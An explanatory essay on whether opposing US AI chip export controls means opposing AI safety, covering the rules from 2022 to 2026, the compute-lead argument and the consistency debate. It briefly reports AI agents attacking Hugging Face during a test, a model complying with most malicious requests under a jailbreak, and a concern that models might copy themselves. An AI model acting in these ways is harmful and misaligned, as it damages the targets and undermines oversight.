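# Does Opposing AI Chip Export Controls Amount to Opposing AI Safety?

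## What the chip controls restrict and what the charge against their opponents can mean

Since October 2022, the United States has required a government licence to sell the most advanced artificial intelligence chips to China. This is an export control, a rule that bans the sale of certain goods to certain countries or buyers, or requires a licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces these rules. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, has the most at stake, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has lobbied for years against many of the restrictions.

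The controls have also divided people who worry about AI safety. AI safety here means reducing the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, whether because humans lose control of it or because someone uses it for grave harm, such as making a biological weapon. Some of these people hold that opposing the chip controls amounts to opposing AI safety. Others who share their fear reply that the controls serve American advantage, intensify a race with China, or push China to build better chips of its own. The charge is hard to assess partly because the US government has rewritten the controls several times, so "opposing the controls" can describe quite different positions. People who make the charge can also mean at least three things by "amounts to".

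### Why a government can control AI chips at all

Developers train an AI model by running huge quantities of data through it and adjusting it as they go. This takes processing power, called compute, as does running the finished model for users. A developer with more compute can train larger models, try more ideas and run more copies of a model at once. Developers of frontier models, the most capable at any given time, therefore spend heavily on it. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites the International Energy Agency's finding that capital spending by five large technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and is expected to rise a further 75% in 2026.

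How much compute a developer has depends on how many chips it owns or rents and how good they are. Governments can control chips more easily than the other ingredients of a model because chips are physical objects that officials can count, test and stop at a border. The algorithms, much of the data and the weights (the learned numbers that make up the finished model) are information, which anyone who gets hold of it can easily copy.

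The supply chain is also very narrow. Only a few companies can make the chips, as ABC News notes, and the chips depend on high-bandwidth memory that is itself scarce. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Three companies make almost all the memory. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law covers a chip made abroad if its maker relied on certain American technology, software or equipment. Practically every advanced chip factory does, so the United States can require a license for a sale between a Taiwanese factory and a Chinese buyer, even if the chip never enters the country.

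This leverage lasts only while China cannot make comparable chips in comparable numbers. Even then, buyers can sometimes get around it by smuggling chips or renting them in another country.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The rules measure chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H200, two generations behind its newest chip, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800.

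The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) began the series in October 2022 by requiring a licence for China-bound chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. It also restricted chipmaking equipment. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers versions of its chips with slower links. These chips complied with the rule and were still very good for training AI.

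A year later the Bureau closed that gap with a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density, or processing power per unit of chip area, and in effect extended licensing to 43 countries through which chips might reach China, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. The requirement has also covered companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, a point the Bureau repeated in its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

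In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau went much further with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, which applied to the whole world. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), eighteen allies could buy without limit, arms-embargoed countries such as China faced a presumption of denial (officials refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to), and every other country received a default allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H200s. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. Buyers and sellers never had to comply with it. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it,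 while leaving the older controls on China in place.

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip for China, to stay within the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip there, which stopped sales. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the proceeds.

Then came the H200, which is far more powerful. President Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers, and on 15 January 2026 the Bureau put the policy into law with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The change sounds procedural. Officials had reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial; now they would judge them case by case. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and exchange data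 with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X pass, and so do weaker chips, while Nvidia's flagship Blackwell chips do not. The exporter must also meet a number of conditions:

- The exports must not delay any American customer's order, or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- The total TPP shipped to China and Macau must not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers in the same product since its launch. A company that had sold 600,000 of a chip at home could send at most 300,000 to China, and the ceiling rises with every further American sale.
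- The chips must not go to military or intelligence users, or serve nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work, and such users must not reach them remotely.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and secure the site. If it rents out computing power, it may not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to users it has not disclosed, unless the Bureau agrees.
- An independent American laboratory, working on American soil, must confirm each shipment's specifications, though it may test a sample.

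These conditions cover who gets the chips and for what purpose, but not how a Chinese developer tests its models or guards against losing control of them.

The government collects the 25% payment that Trump announced along with the sales through an import tariff, which is separate from the licence rule but covers chips at the same performance thresholds. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes the tariff as a parallel measure. The easier licence review covers only exports from the United States, and chips shipped to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States first, where the tariff applies. US approval has not guaranteed delivery, because Beijing has restricted some of the purchases, as Nvidia reported to its regulator in August 2026.

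The newest rule covers chip rental. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still pay a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore to use them. The Bureau had long advised that selling computing capacity fell outside export law because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the interim rule that the Bureau filed on 16 November 2026 as a significant exception to that advice. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. That threshold equals about 760 H200s, far fewer than the 100,000-plus chips that the largest training clusters have held since 2024.

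Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes more of the rule's terms. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers operators that take on Chinese customers after buying the chips, and those that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Citing the risk of diversion, the Bureau now requires licences for shipments to five more countries, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts some American-owned buyers. The rule formally rescinded most of the diffusion rule, which the government had stopped defending eighteen months earlier. The new rule took effect on 19 November, and the Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

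### What an opponent may be opposing

With a history like this, someone who "opposes the controls" may have any of several targets in mind.

Few prominent figures say they oppose all restrictions on selling AI chips to China. Even Huang, the most frequent target of the charge, argues against a blanket ban but accepts that national security should limit sales, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

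Much more often, the dispute is over where to set a threshold, and opponents may want it stricter or looser. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that not selling chips to China was the right strategy, which puts him against the H200 policy as too permissive. Huang wanted the H200 on sale. Both have opposed American chip rules as they stood, so it would be odd to bring the same charge against both.

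Opposing the diffusion rule is different from opposing the controls on China. A government or company could think it unwise to ration chips for India or Poland, neither of which was among the eighteen allies, and still want to keep every control on China. The Trump administration took roughly this approach in May 2025. Morrison Foerster says American partners and allies protested the rule alongside industry.

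The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion column from December 2026, discusses several bills in Congress. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block licences for countries such as China, much as it can with arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking for advanced processors. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to stop servicing Chinese chipmaking tools. The GAIN AI Act, which Congress left out of its defence bill in late 2025, would have given American buyers priority for chips. Each bill is open to a different objection. Objecting to priority for American buyers is hardly objecting to safety, and someone can doubt that Congress should rule on individual licences, or worry that hackers could exploit a tracking function, without having any view on whether China should get H200s.

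According to WilmerHale, the Bureau had earlier urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new statutory power to regulate rented computing. A lawyer could consistently support that act and oppose the November remote-access rule if she thinks the Bureau has claimed a power that Congress never gave it. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would apply the rule worldwide, and that it backs legislation to give the rule explicit legal authority. Nvidia therefore now supports one important control, while its chief executive still argues against a ban.

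### Three readings of the charge

If someone opposes a particular control on chips for China, what would it mean for that to amount to opposing AI safety?

The charge can be true **by definition**, if AI safety is taken to include chip controls, so that rejecting them means rejecting part of it. Suppose a coalition's charter lists chip controls among the measures it calls AI safety. An engineer who has spent years testing models for dangerous biological knowledge writes to her local newspaper against the controls because she thinks smuggling makes them useless. Her letter changes nobody's vote. She opposes part of AI safety in the charter's sense, but she has not made a catastrophe any likelier, and she clearly cares about preventing one.

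**By effect.** The charge can mean that opposing the controls makes catastrophe more likely, whatever the opponent intends. An adviser might fear an AI catastrophe more than anything else, believe that the controls will frighten China into cutting corners, and persuade a president to lift them. If he is wrong, and a reckless laboratory that had been short of chips now gets enough to train a dangerous model it could not have trained before, his opposition has damaged safety. But he was not indifferent to safety, and if "safety" means an aim rather than a list of measures, he did not oppose it by definition either.

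**By attitude.** The charge can mean that a person's opposition shows they do not care enough about the risk. For example, a shareholder might campaign against a chip-tracking bill because it would cut his dividends, and shrug when asked about catastrophe. If the bill relied on a device that does not work, its defeat would not change the danger, and the charge would be true only of his attitude.

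The definition reading is the weakest of these, at least if AI safety means reducing the chance of catastrophe. Chip controls are then a means to that end, and whether they serve it is a question of fact that a definition cannot settle. A defender might answer that some means are hard to separate from the end, since few people would believe someone who claimed to want fewer drunk-driving deaths but fought every law against drunk driving. But we would doubt him because such laws work or because his record suggests he does not care, and those are the effect and attitude readings.

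The history of the rules also counts against the definition reading. The Bureau tightened the controls in 2023, relaxed them for the H200 in January 2026 and tightened them again in November. If safety by definition includes whatever controls are in force, its meaning changed with each revision. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau justified the controls mainly by citing China's military modernization, weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance, rather than AI catastrophe. The concern with weapons of mass destruction overlaps with grave misuse of AI, but the list does not include loss of human control. A policy can reduce a risk that its makers did not have in mind, but then the argument for it depends on its effect.

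On the effect reading, evidence can count for or against the charge. But the charge needs more detail than people usually give: which control they mean, what alternative they are comparing it with, and how much difference this opponent's resistance made. This reading can also count against a control's supporters. If a control speeds up Chinese chipmaking or provokes a more careless race, and that harm outweighs its benefits, then on this reading its supporters are the ones working against safety, however much they care about it.

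Settling the attitude reading would take evidence about a person, such as whether he would change his mind if he learned that the controls did reduce the risk, or whether he backs other precautions that go against his own interests. Opposition alone is weak evidence, since some opponents take the risk very seriously. The danger is in confusing one reading with another. A critic shows, or thinks he has shown, that selling chips raises the risk, and concludes that the seller does not care about it. The seller replies, perhaps truthfully, that she cares a great deal, and mistakenly thinks she has answered the argument about the chips.

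## The case that opposing the controls is opposing safety

People who argue carefully for the charge mostly mean it as a claim about effects, and their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. How capable a developer's models are depends heavily on how much compute it has.
2. Export controls hold down the compute that Chinese developers can get.
3. The gap in compute puts American developers ahead, which gives them time.
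4. They can spend some of that time on safeguards without losing the lead.
5. A frontier with fewer rivals at it is easier to govern.
6. So the controls are a safeguard, and whoever weakens them removes one.

A good deal of evidence supports the claims about chips and the lead they give a developer. The claims about safeguards and governing are weaker because they only concern what a lead makes possible. If American developers use the extra time to go faster, the controls have not improved safety. The conclusion also depends on the controls not doing enough harm elsewhere to cancel the benefit, for instance by frightening China into carelessness.

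Dario Amodei has made most of this argument in public since January 2025, though not all at once.

### From chips to a lead

That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to American ones at what looked like a tiny fraction of the cost. Nvidia's shares fell about 17%. DeepSeek's success under the controls suggested that chips might matter less than people had thought. Amodei had just called for stronger controls in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), written for The Wall Street Journal with the former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger. He replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that R1 made the controls more important.

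He starts from scaling laws, which describe how models get smoothly better as developers put more into training them. In his invented example, a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If someone finds a trick that halves the cost of training a given model, developers spend the same money or more to get a better one, because a smarter model is worth so much. Once everybody has the trick, the developer with more chips is still ahead.

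DeepSeek wasn't very short of chips by the standards of the time. Amodei cited reports that it had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth around $1 billion, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the big American companies had. He reasoned that any H100s among them must have been smuggled, because the controls had always covered that chip, though Nvidia said that DeepSeek had complied with the rules. The rest were reportedly H800s, which Nvidia had probably shipped before the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, and H20s, which were still legal. Amodei argued that traders could hide $1 billion of business but would struggle to hide $100 billion. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips, most likely in 2026 or 2027, and thought that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them.

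His view of compute has held up fairly well. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimates that compute for the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. The experiments that lead to better methods also require compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research, rather than for training or running its public models.

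Chinese developers have found ways to get more from limited computing power, though. In testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described their heavy use of designs that switch on only part of a model for each piece of text, and a DeepSeek technique that cuts the computation and memory a model needs. These clearly help, but the heads of Chinese companies still complain about chips. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* adds that Chinese developers, especially start-ups, are also short of capital, so the controls can't explain the whole gap.

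The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimates that ten times the compute gives a lead of one to two years. That fits the growth rate above. If the largest training runs grow 4.2-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the compute reaches the leader's current level after log 10 ÷ log 4.2, or about 1.6 years, and a developer with half the compute gets there in about six months.

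Estimates of the actual lead in models seem shorter than that. Alexander thought in late 2025 that America had about ten times China's compute, yet Brookings estimates that Chinese models are behind by "several months or more", and Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, also puts the American lead at several months at least. Anthropic blames the short lead on loopholes in the controls and on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. It thinks closing off both could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. So the chip controls may be necessary for a long lead, but by Anthropic's account they aren't enough by themselves. Theft could also undo a long lead. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that keeping a foreign state from stealing the best models for two years would be "quite challenging".

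### What the time is for

The DeepSeek essay is hardly about AI safety in the sense of preventing a catastrophe. Amodei describes two possible worlds. In one, China gets millions of chips, and both it and the United States have very powerful AI. He fears that China would then put more of its AI to military use. In the other, only the United States and its allies have very powerful AI, at least for a while, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. In a footnote, he states the aim as preventing authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance.

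Amodei made the safety argument soon afterwards, when ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider asked how someone who had warned about racing could favour export controls. He answered that if the United States and China were neck and neck, it would be rational for both to keep pushing, whatever the danger, and for Congress to reject safety laws, because the objection that China would jump ahead would be "absolutely correct". With a two-year lead, he said, American developers might spend six months of it making sure their systems are safe and still be ahead.

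He then explained why he prefers controls to simply going faster. A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up takes time away from careful work and holding the rival back doesn't, so controls loosen the trade-off between being first and being careful. He was tentative about all this, saying that it might be futile and that a gap of more than two years wasn't feasible.

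Governance is relevant because one law can cover all American companies. If Congress requires a test, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the rest have to run it, and each knows that the others are too. No such law covers both American and Chinese companies. Amodei called the situation "Hobbesian international anarchy" and thought that treaties or shared goals might make things 10% safer.

So "fewer rivals at the frontier" has to mean fewer governments. Some of the chips kept out of China go to American companies, and a larger supply lets more of those companies reach the frontier. In the same interview, Amodei already counted three to five of them there. If the danger is that many developers are building powerful systems at once, chip controls may not reduce it much. The argument would then depend on Washington passing laws that bind all of those developers.

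Anthropic also wants Chinese developers to stay behind because, it argues, they take fewer precautions. Its 2028 paper reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a finding by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that one version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often release their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards. Anthropic competes with these companies, but the 94% figure comes from a government test. That figure supports a worry about misuse, though such a test reveals little about whether humans might lose control of a system.

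By December 2025 Anthropic was making the argument in the Senate, where Chhabra (2025) testified for the company that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor within a government's control that could let China close the gap. At Davos the next month, days after the Bureau had opened the way for H200 sales, Amodei compared selling Nvidia's chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. According to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026), a short news summary, he also suggested that America was "many years" ahead. That is hard to reconcile with the two-year ceiling he had given ChinaTalk, or with the several months in his company's paper four months later. It also weakens the argument, because a country that is many years ahead could spend six months on testing with or without another round of controls.

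Anthropic's 2028 paper describes two futures. In one, Washington tightens the controls and stops distillation, and democracies hold a clear lead. In the other, Washington does neither, and Chinese developers catch up using American compute. Anthropic argues that close competition would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. The company supports talks with China about safety and thinks they would go best from a position of large advantage.

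In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should improve its models more slowly. Two developments had persuaded him: AI was starting to speed up the building of its own successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and that democracies agree on standards and limits, then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he wrote that democracies should keep the biggest lead they can, so that they have "breathing room" while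 they slow down, and should stop selling AI chips to China.

Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, summed up the last step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In 2025 he had talked of using six months of a two-year lead, but now he hoped to gain a year or two, which may be longer than the whole lead Anthropic had estimated in May. If so, either China would have to slow down as well or the lead would have to grow first.

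That explains why he pairs talks with controls, but it is unclear whether the two can work together. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter essay by Alberto, quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which dismissed the September plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development through technological barriers.

Anthropic would also gain commercially if Chinese rivals stayed behind, but people with no such stake have reached the same conclusion. Alexander works for no AI developer and fears hostile superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. He opposes chip sales because he doesn't want dictators to get it. He also favors devices that let governments see where chips are, which would help stop smuggling now and could later help governments check compliance with an agreed pause.

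Zvi Mowshowitz, another independent writer, who posts as thezvi, argued in *Please Do Not Sell B30A Chips to China* against selling China a cut-down version of Nvidia's flagship chip. But he has little faith in what Anthropic would do with a lead. In December 2026, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he called the standard of safety Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate". Someone can therefore think that arming a competitor is dangerous and also that the leader isn't careful enough. On that view, the controls prevent something worse but don't make the leader's own models much safer.

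### What the forecasts for 2026 assumed

Alexander's case against chip sales rests on forecasts in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The question in October 2025 was whether to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, which would have had half the processing power of its flagship B300 at about half the price. The Institute opposed the sale. Alexander reports that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if no chips got through, about 10 times as much with smuggling, and about twice as much if Nvidia could sell the B30A.

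The Institute counts all chips in B300 equivalents, so a weaker chip counts as a fraction of one. It forecasts that in 2026 American companies will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies 167,000. It assumes that three-quarters of the American chips that don't go to China stay in the United States. With no sales to China and no smuggling, the United States would add 0.75 × 6.89 million, or 5.17 million, which is 31 times China's 167,000.

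The smuggling figure starts from an estimate that 140,000 chips, about 4% of American output, reached China illegally in 2024. Assuming the same share for 2026 gives China another 276,000 chips and lowers the ratio to between 11 and 12, which Alexander rounds to 10. The figures for legal sales are based on precedent. China provided 26% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. The higher figure of 45% comes from 2024, when Chinese buyers stockpiled chipmaking equipment and several foreign suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue in China.

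| Scenario for 2026 | American chips reaching China (in B300s) | US advantage if factories can make extra chips | US advantage if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sales, no smuggling | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| No sales, smuggling at the 2024 rate | about 276,000 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| B30A sales at 26% of Nvidia's planned output | about 1.1 million | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| B30A sales at 45% of Nvidia's planned output | about 2 million | 2.4 | 1.7 |
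| All American chip firms sell at 45% | about 3.1 million | 1.6 | 0.9 |

In the last column, every chip that goes to China is one that someone else doesn't get, so China ends up slightly ahead in the most extreme case.

The figure of 31 depends mostly on how few chips China makes. If Chinese companies made twice as many as the Institute expected, it would drop to about 15, while the 2.4 would only drop to about 2.3. A later study, Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), put the advantage without exports at 21 to 49 times, depending on how one measures chip performance. Large legal sales bring the ratio down to low single figures on almost any assumption, so that part of the forecast is more reliable.

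The ratios also cover only the compute that each country adds in one year, leaving out chips already in data centres. The Institute put America's advantage in existing AI supercomputers at about five times. The smuggling rate is a guess from 2024 data. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that recent news suggested vast quantities of the most advanced American AI technology had got past the controls. If so, the controls as enforced were giving the United States a smaller advantage than the table's second row suggests.

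These forecasts were about the B30A, which the administration turned down in November 2025. A month later it approved the H200, with a ceiling on volume. By March 2026, Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the ceiling would allow up to a million H200s, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make itself that year. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new ones by early March, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Beijing's approval, though Huang said later that month that it would resume.

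A million H200s amount to about 263,000 B300s, slightly less than the Institute expected smugglers to bring in. In the October model, they would reduce the ratio from 31 to about 12 with no smuggling, and to about 7 with smuggling. That is a real loss for anyone who wants a long lead, but much smaller than the drop to 2 that Alexander warned about.

The Institute also finds that making H200s for China could reduce the supply of newer chips to American buyers, because it uses scarce memory and factory time. In the tight market of 2026, each H200 made for China could displace newer chips with 1.7 times its processing power. If the Institute is right, officials who strictly enforced the January rule's condition on factory capacity would refuse most sales of newly made H200s.

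### The consistency argument

Alexander uses the forecasts against people who say AI safety rules would make America lose the race with China. He first estimates what the rules would cost. The main bills of 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report to the government if they could. By his estimate, METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a large developer to do the same, a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the cost closer to 1%, and he allows another 1% for future rules. Together, these would shrink a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8 times.

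Selling the B30A would have shrunk the lead to a factor of about 2. Alexander concludes that someone who rejects a safety rule because it might reduce the lead by 2% can't consistently support chip sales that would reduce it by 80%.

Alexander considers three replies a critic might make. The first is that selling chips keeps China from learning to make its own, which Alexander thinks has never worked with any other technology. The second is that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient. But then safety rules a hundred times stricter should make American engineers more efficient too, which he says the people who make this argument never accept. The third is that the lead should stay modest so as not to panic Beijing, but a critic who believes this has no reason to object if a safety rule shrinks the lead a little. Alexander's answers to the second and third replies hold even if he is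 wrong about chips, because they rely only on applying the critic's own reasoning to both policies.

A critic can reply that he cares about a different lead, such as American companies' share of the world market for AI hardware, and that chip sales increase it. Alexander doesn't consider this reply, though he thinks China's best chance lies in applications, such as drones and factories, rather than in models. The critic would still have to explain how rules for a few large developers would hurt American chip sales.

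Alexander's main example is David Sacks, the White House "AI and crypto czar", who opposed safety regulation and, Alexander says, helped try to dismantle the controls. The newspaper report Alexander quotes is mostly about Sacks's dislike of the diffusion rule, which someone could oppose while wanting to keep every control on China. The report also says Sacks doubted whether selling AI chips abroad was bad for America at all, which comes closer to supporting Alexander's claim.

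Where the argument applies, it shows that a critic can't use the size of the compute lead to justify both opposing safety rules and supporting chip sales. He can turn against chip sales and keep opposing safety rules, as many China hawks would. Or he can drop his objection to safety rules and keep supporting chip sales, which is consistent, though the six steps still count against him if they are sound. Alexander suspects that people who hold both positions are telling a story about regulation in which "safety" makes a convenient villain. That may be true of some of them, but people often hold conflicting views because they have never compared them.

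The 1 to 2% figure also applies to the 2025 bills, and Amodei asked for much more in September 2026. At the growth rate CFR gives, a developer that stood still for a year while its rival kept growing would see a tenfold advantage fall to about 2.4, roughly what the Institute expected from large B30A sales. Amodei isn't proposing to stand still, and he wants rivals to slow down too, but supporters of pacing can no longer tell critics that its effect on the lead is too small to matter. They can still ask those critics to consider how much chip sales would reduce the lead.

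In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published in Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan disputes the estimate even for the smaller rules. He argues that a company can't treat safety work as a separate budget item, because it slows everyone else down. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of its 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but he thinks it slows the company by far more than that. Rules also tend to grow, as they did for banks after 2008 and airlines after 2001. If AI soon starts improving itself and China is close behind, even a month's delay might matter.

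This is a fair objection to the 2% estimate, but the estimate would have to be far too low for the objection to save the critics' argument. To shrink a tenfold advantage as much as the B30A would have, safety rules would have to make American training five times as expensive. Even if Alexander's estimate is ten times too low and the rules add 20% to the cost, the advantage only falls to about eightfold.

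Krishnan agrees that some of those critics argue in bad faith, and thinks that chip embargoes are "probably good, even though it helps Huawei", China's main maker of AI chips. The consistency argument doesn't apply to him, because he is wary of safety rules but supports the embargo. Nor does it apply to someone who wants strict rules for American developers and thinks that selling H200s does little harm. To show that she is working against safety, her critics would have to show that going from 31 to 12, or from 12 to 7, takes away time that American developers would have used to make their models safer.

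## The case that the controls serve American advantage, not safety

The US government has given many reasons for keeping advanced chips from China, but few if any concern buying time for safety work. Opponents of the controls can therefore argue that if Washington restricts chips to keep America ahead, they are objecting to a way of keeping America ahead, and their views on AI catastrophe are a separate matter. They can cite both officials' statements and the design of the rules.

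### What officials have said the controls are for

When the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the controls in October 2022, it said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous military systems, and design and test weapons, including nuclear ones. It also said China was using AI surveillance tools on its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". In each case the danger comes from a government whose AI works as intended. The bureau did not cite loss of human control, either then or in the 2023 rule. Its formal ground for the 2022 controls was "regional stability".

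The diffusion rule of January 2025 came closer to AI safety. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that a model trained on chemical or biological data could help people without expert knowledge design and make weapons cheaply. Preventing such misuse is part of AI safety. The Bureau's other examples were military and intelligence uses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, which are also things people do with AI.

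But officials mostly presented even this rule as a way to stay ahead. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails" and praised the rule for "keeping frontier training at home". In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan spoke of a responsibility "to preserve and extend American AI leadership". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) said the rule made chip sales a diplomatic tool that Washington could use to extract geopolitical and technological concessions.

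Trump's officials loosened the controls for much the same reason. When the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the H200 policy in January 2026, it cited the need to maintain America's "technological superiority". Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau, said in its press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that Trump talked about jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was blunter in 2025, when the administration let Nvidia sell the weaker H20 again. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), he wanted to sell China enough that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack".

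Opponents of these sales also argued in terms of American advantage. Phenomenal World quotes a letter to Lutnick in which security experts and former officials from Trump's first term said that selling the H20 endangered America's "economic and military edge" in AI. After Trump announced the H200 decision, Sullivan told The New York Times, "We are literally handing away our advantage." So the public dispute in Washington has been largely about which policy keeps America further ahead, with one side measuring that lead by chips and the other by customers.

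Official reasons aren't a perfect guide to what officials were thinking. The Bureau writes its rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which ties national security to American leadership in science and technology in a passage the diffusion rule quotes. A lawyer drafting a rule under that law would mention leadership whatever her superiors privately feared. Chris Miller, who wrote the chip industry history *Chip War*, traces the 2022 controls to a view inside the National Security Council that better chips would advance AI. His account makes AI itself more central to the controls than the Bureau's list of weapons does.

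Someone can take very powerful AI seriously and mainly want to own it, so taking it seriously doesn't make safety the motive. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), which quotes Miller, interprets the Biden administration's thinking as a hope that American companies would reach superintelligence first and so gain a permanent advantage.

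### What the rules ask of developers

The chip controls don't regulate how American developers build AI. OpenAI can buy as many of Nvidia's best chips as it can afford without testing any of its models. The diffusion rule would have required some companies to protect their model weights, and American firms with permission to build data centres around the world would have had to keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States. Those conditions dealt with theft, smuggling and location, and companies never had to comply with them.

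The Bureau has proposed collecting safety information from AI developers, but the proposal had nothing to do with selling chips to China. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register four months before the diffusion rule, would have required American developers of the most powerful models to report to the Bureau every quarter. They would have had to describe the models they were training or planned to train within six months, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. Among other things, the Bureau wanted to know whether a model could help terrorists make biological weapons and whether it could copy itself or spread, which is a question about loss of control.

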